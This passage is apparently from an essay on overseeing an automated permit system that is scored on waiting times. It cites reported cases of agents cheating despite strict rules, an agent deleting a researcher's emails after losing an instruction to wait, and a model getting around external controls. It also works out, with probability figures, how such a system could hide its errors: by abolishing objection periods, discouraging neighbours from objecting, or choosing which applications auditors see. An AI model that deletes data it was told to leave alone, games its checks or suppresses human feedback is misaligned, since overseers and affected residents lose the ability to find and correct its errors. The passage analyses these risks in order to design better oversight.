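Recent evidence suggests that a rule's wording is a weak safeguard by itself. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, strict instructions were much less effective at preventing cheating on harder tasks. In another case, an agent deleted a Meta researcher's emails after losing her instruction to wait.

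Controls outside the conversation cannot disappear in that way, but systems may still get around them, as OpenAI's long-running model did. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention after it retrained that model and added safeguards. This is encouraging, but it is a developer's account of a short period, and it does not show which changes worked because OpenAI made them together.

### What happens when the judgement is gone

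These remedies usually need something from people that a system scored on speed has reason to reduce.

| Remedy | What people have to judge |
|---|---|
| Deference under uncertainty | Whether the proposed action is good |
| Stopping when results get worse | Whether the town is losing, and why |
| Revising the measure | Which omitted features now matter most |
| Scoring deliberation | Whether anybody thought about the answer |
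| Requiring permission | Whether to approve this particular case |

Removing deliberation can therefore hide errors unrelated to waiting times. Suppose the permit system misreads a flood map, which affects 30 of its 1,000 permits in a year. At each affected site, there is a 10% chance that a neighbour notices the error during the objection period and writes to the office. If every application has an objection period, the office has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of receiving at least one such letter. If the system has abolished the period, that chance is zero, and the office doesn't discover the error until cellars flood.

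Keeping the objection period only for the riskiest fifth of applications was the cheapest option in the earlier cost calculation. That calculation included the defects neighbours would catch in the plans, but not what people could learn about the system from their letters. If the flood-map error is equally common in high-risk and low-risk applications, only about 6 of the 30 affected sites still have an objection period, and the chance of at least one letter from those sites falls to 47%. Giving a full period to a random 100 of the other 800 applications would raise that chance to about 61%. It would also add 5,000 days of waiting, which would cost applicants 500,000 euros at 100 euros a day.

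The system can also hide the error without shortening the period. It could write letters that make neighbours less inclined to object. If this lowered the chance of a response at each affected site from 10% to 2%, the chance that the office hears anything would fall from 96% to 45%. An auditor who checked only the number of days would see no change in the procedure.

Some errors can be found without deliberation. A water sensor can detect a flooded cellar, and an automatic test can catch a date the system has misread. A limit on what the system can access also keeps working when nobody is paying attention. But a person has to decide where to put the sensor and what the test should check, and the most useful suggestions may come from people who object.

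Giving a random sample of applications the full objection period would help the office only if someone other than the system chose the sample. A system scored on waiting time would gain by picking the applications least likely to bring a letter of objection, because it could decide those fastest afterwards.
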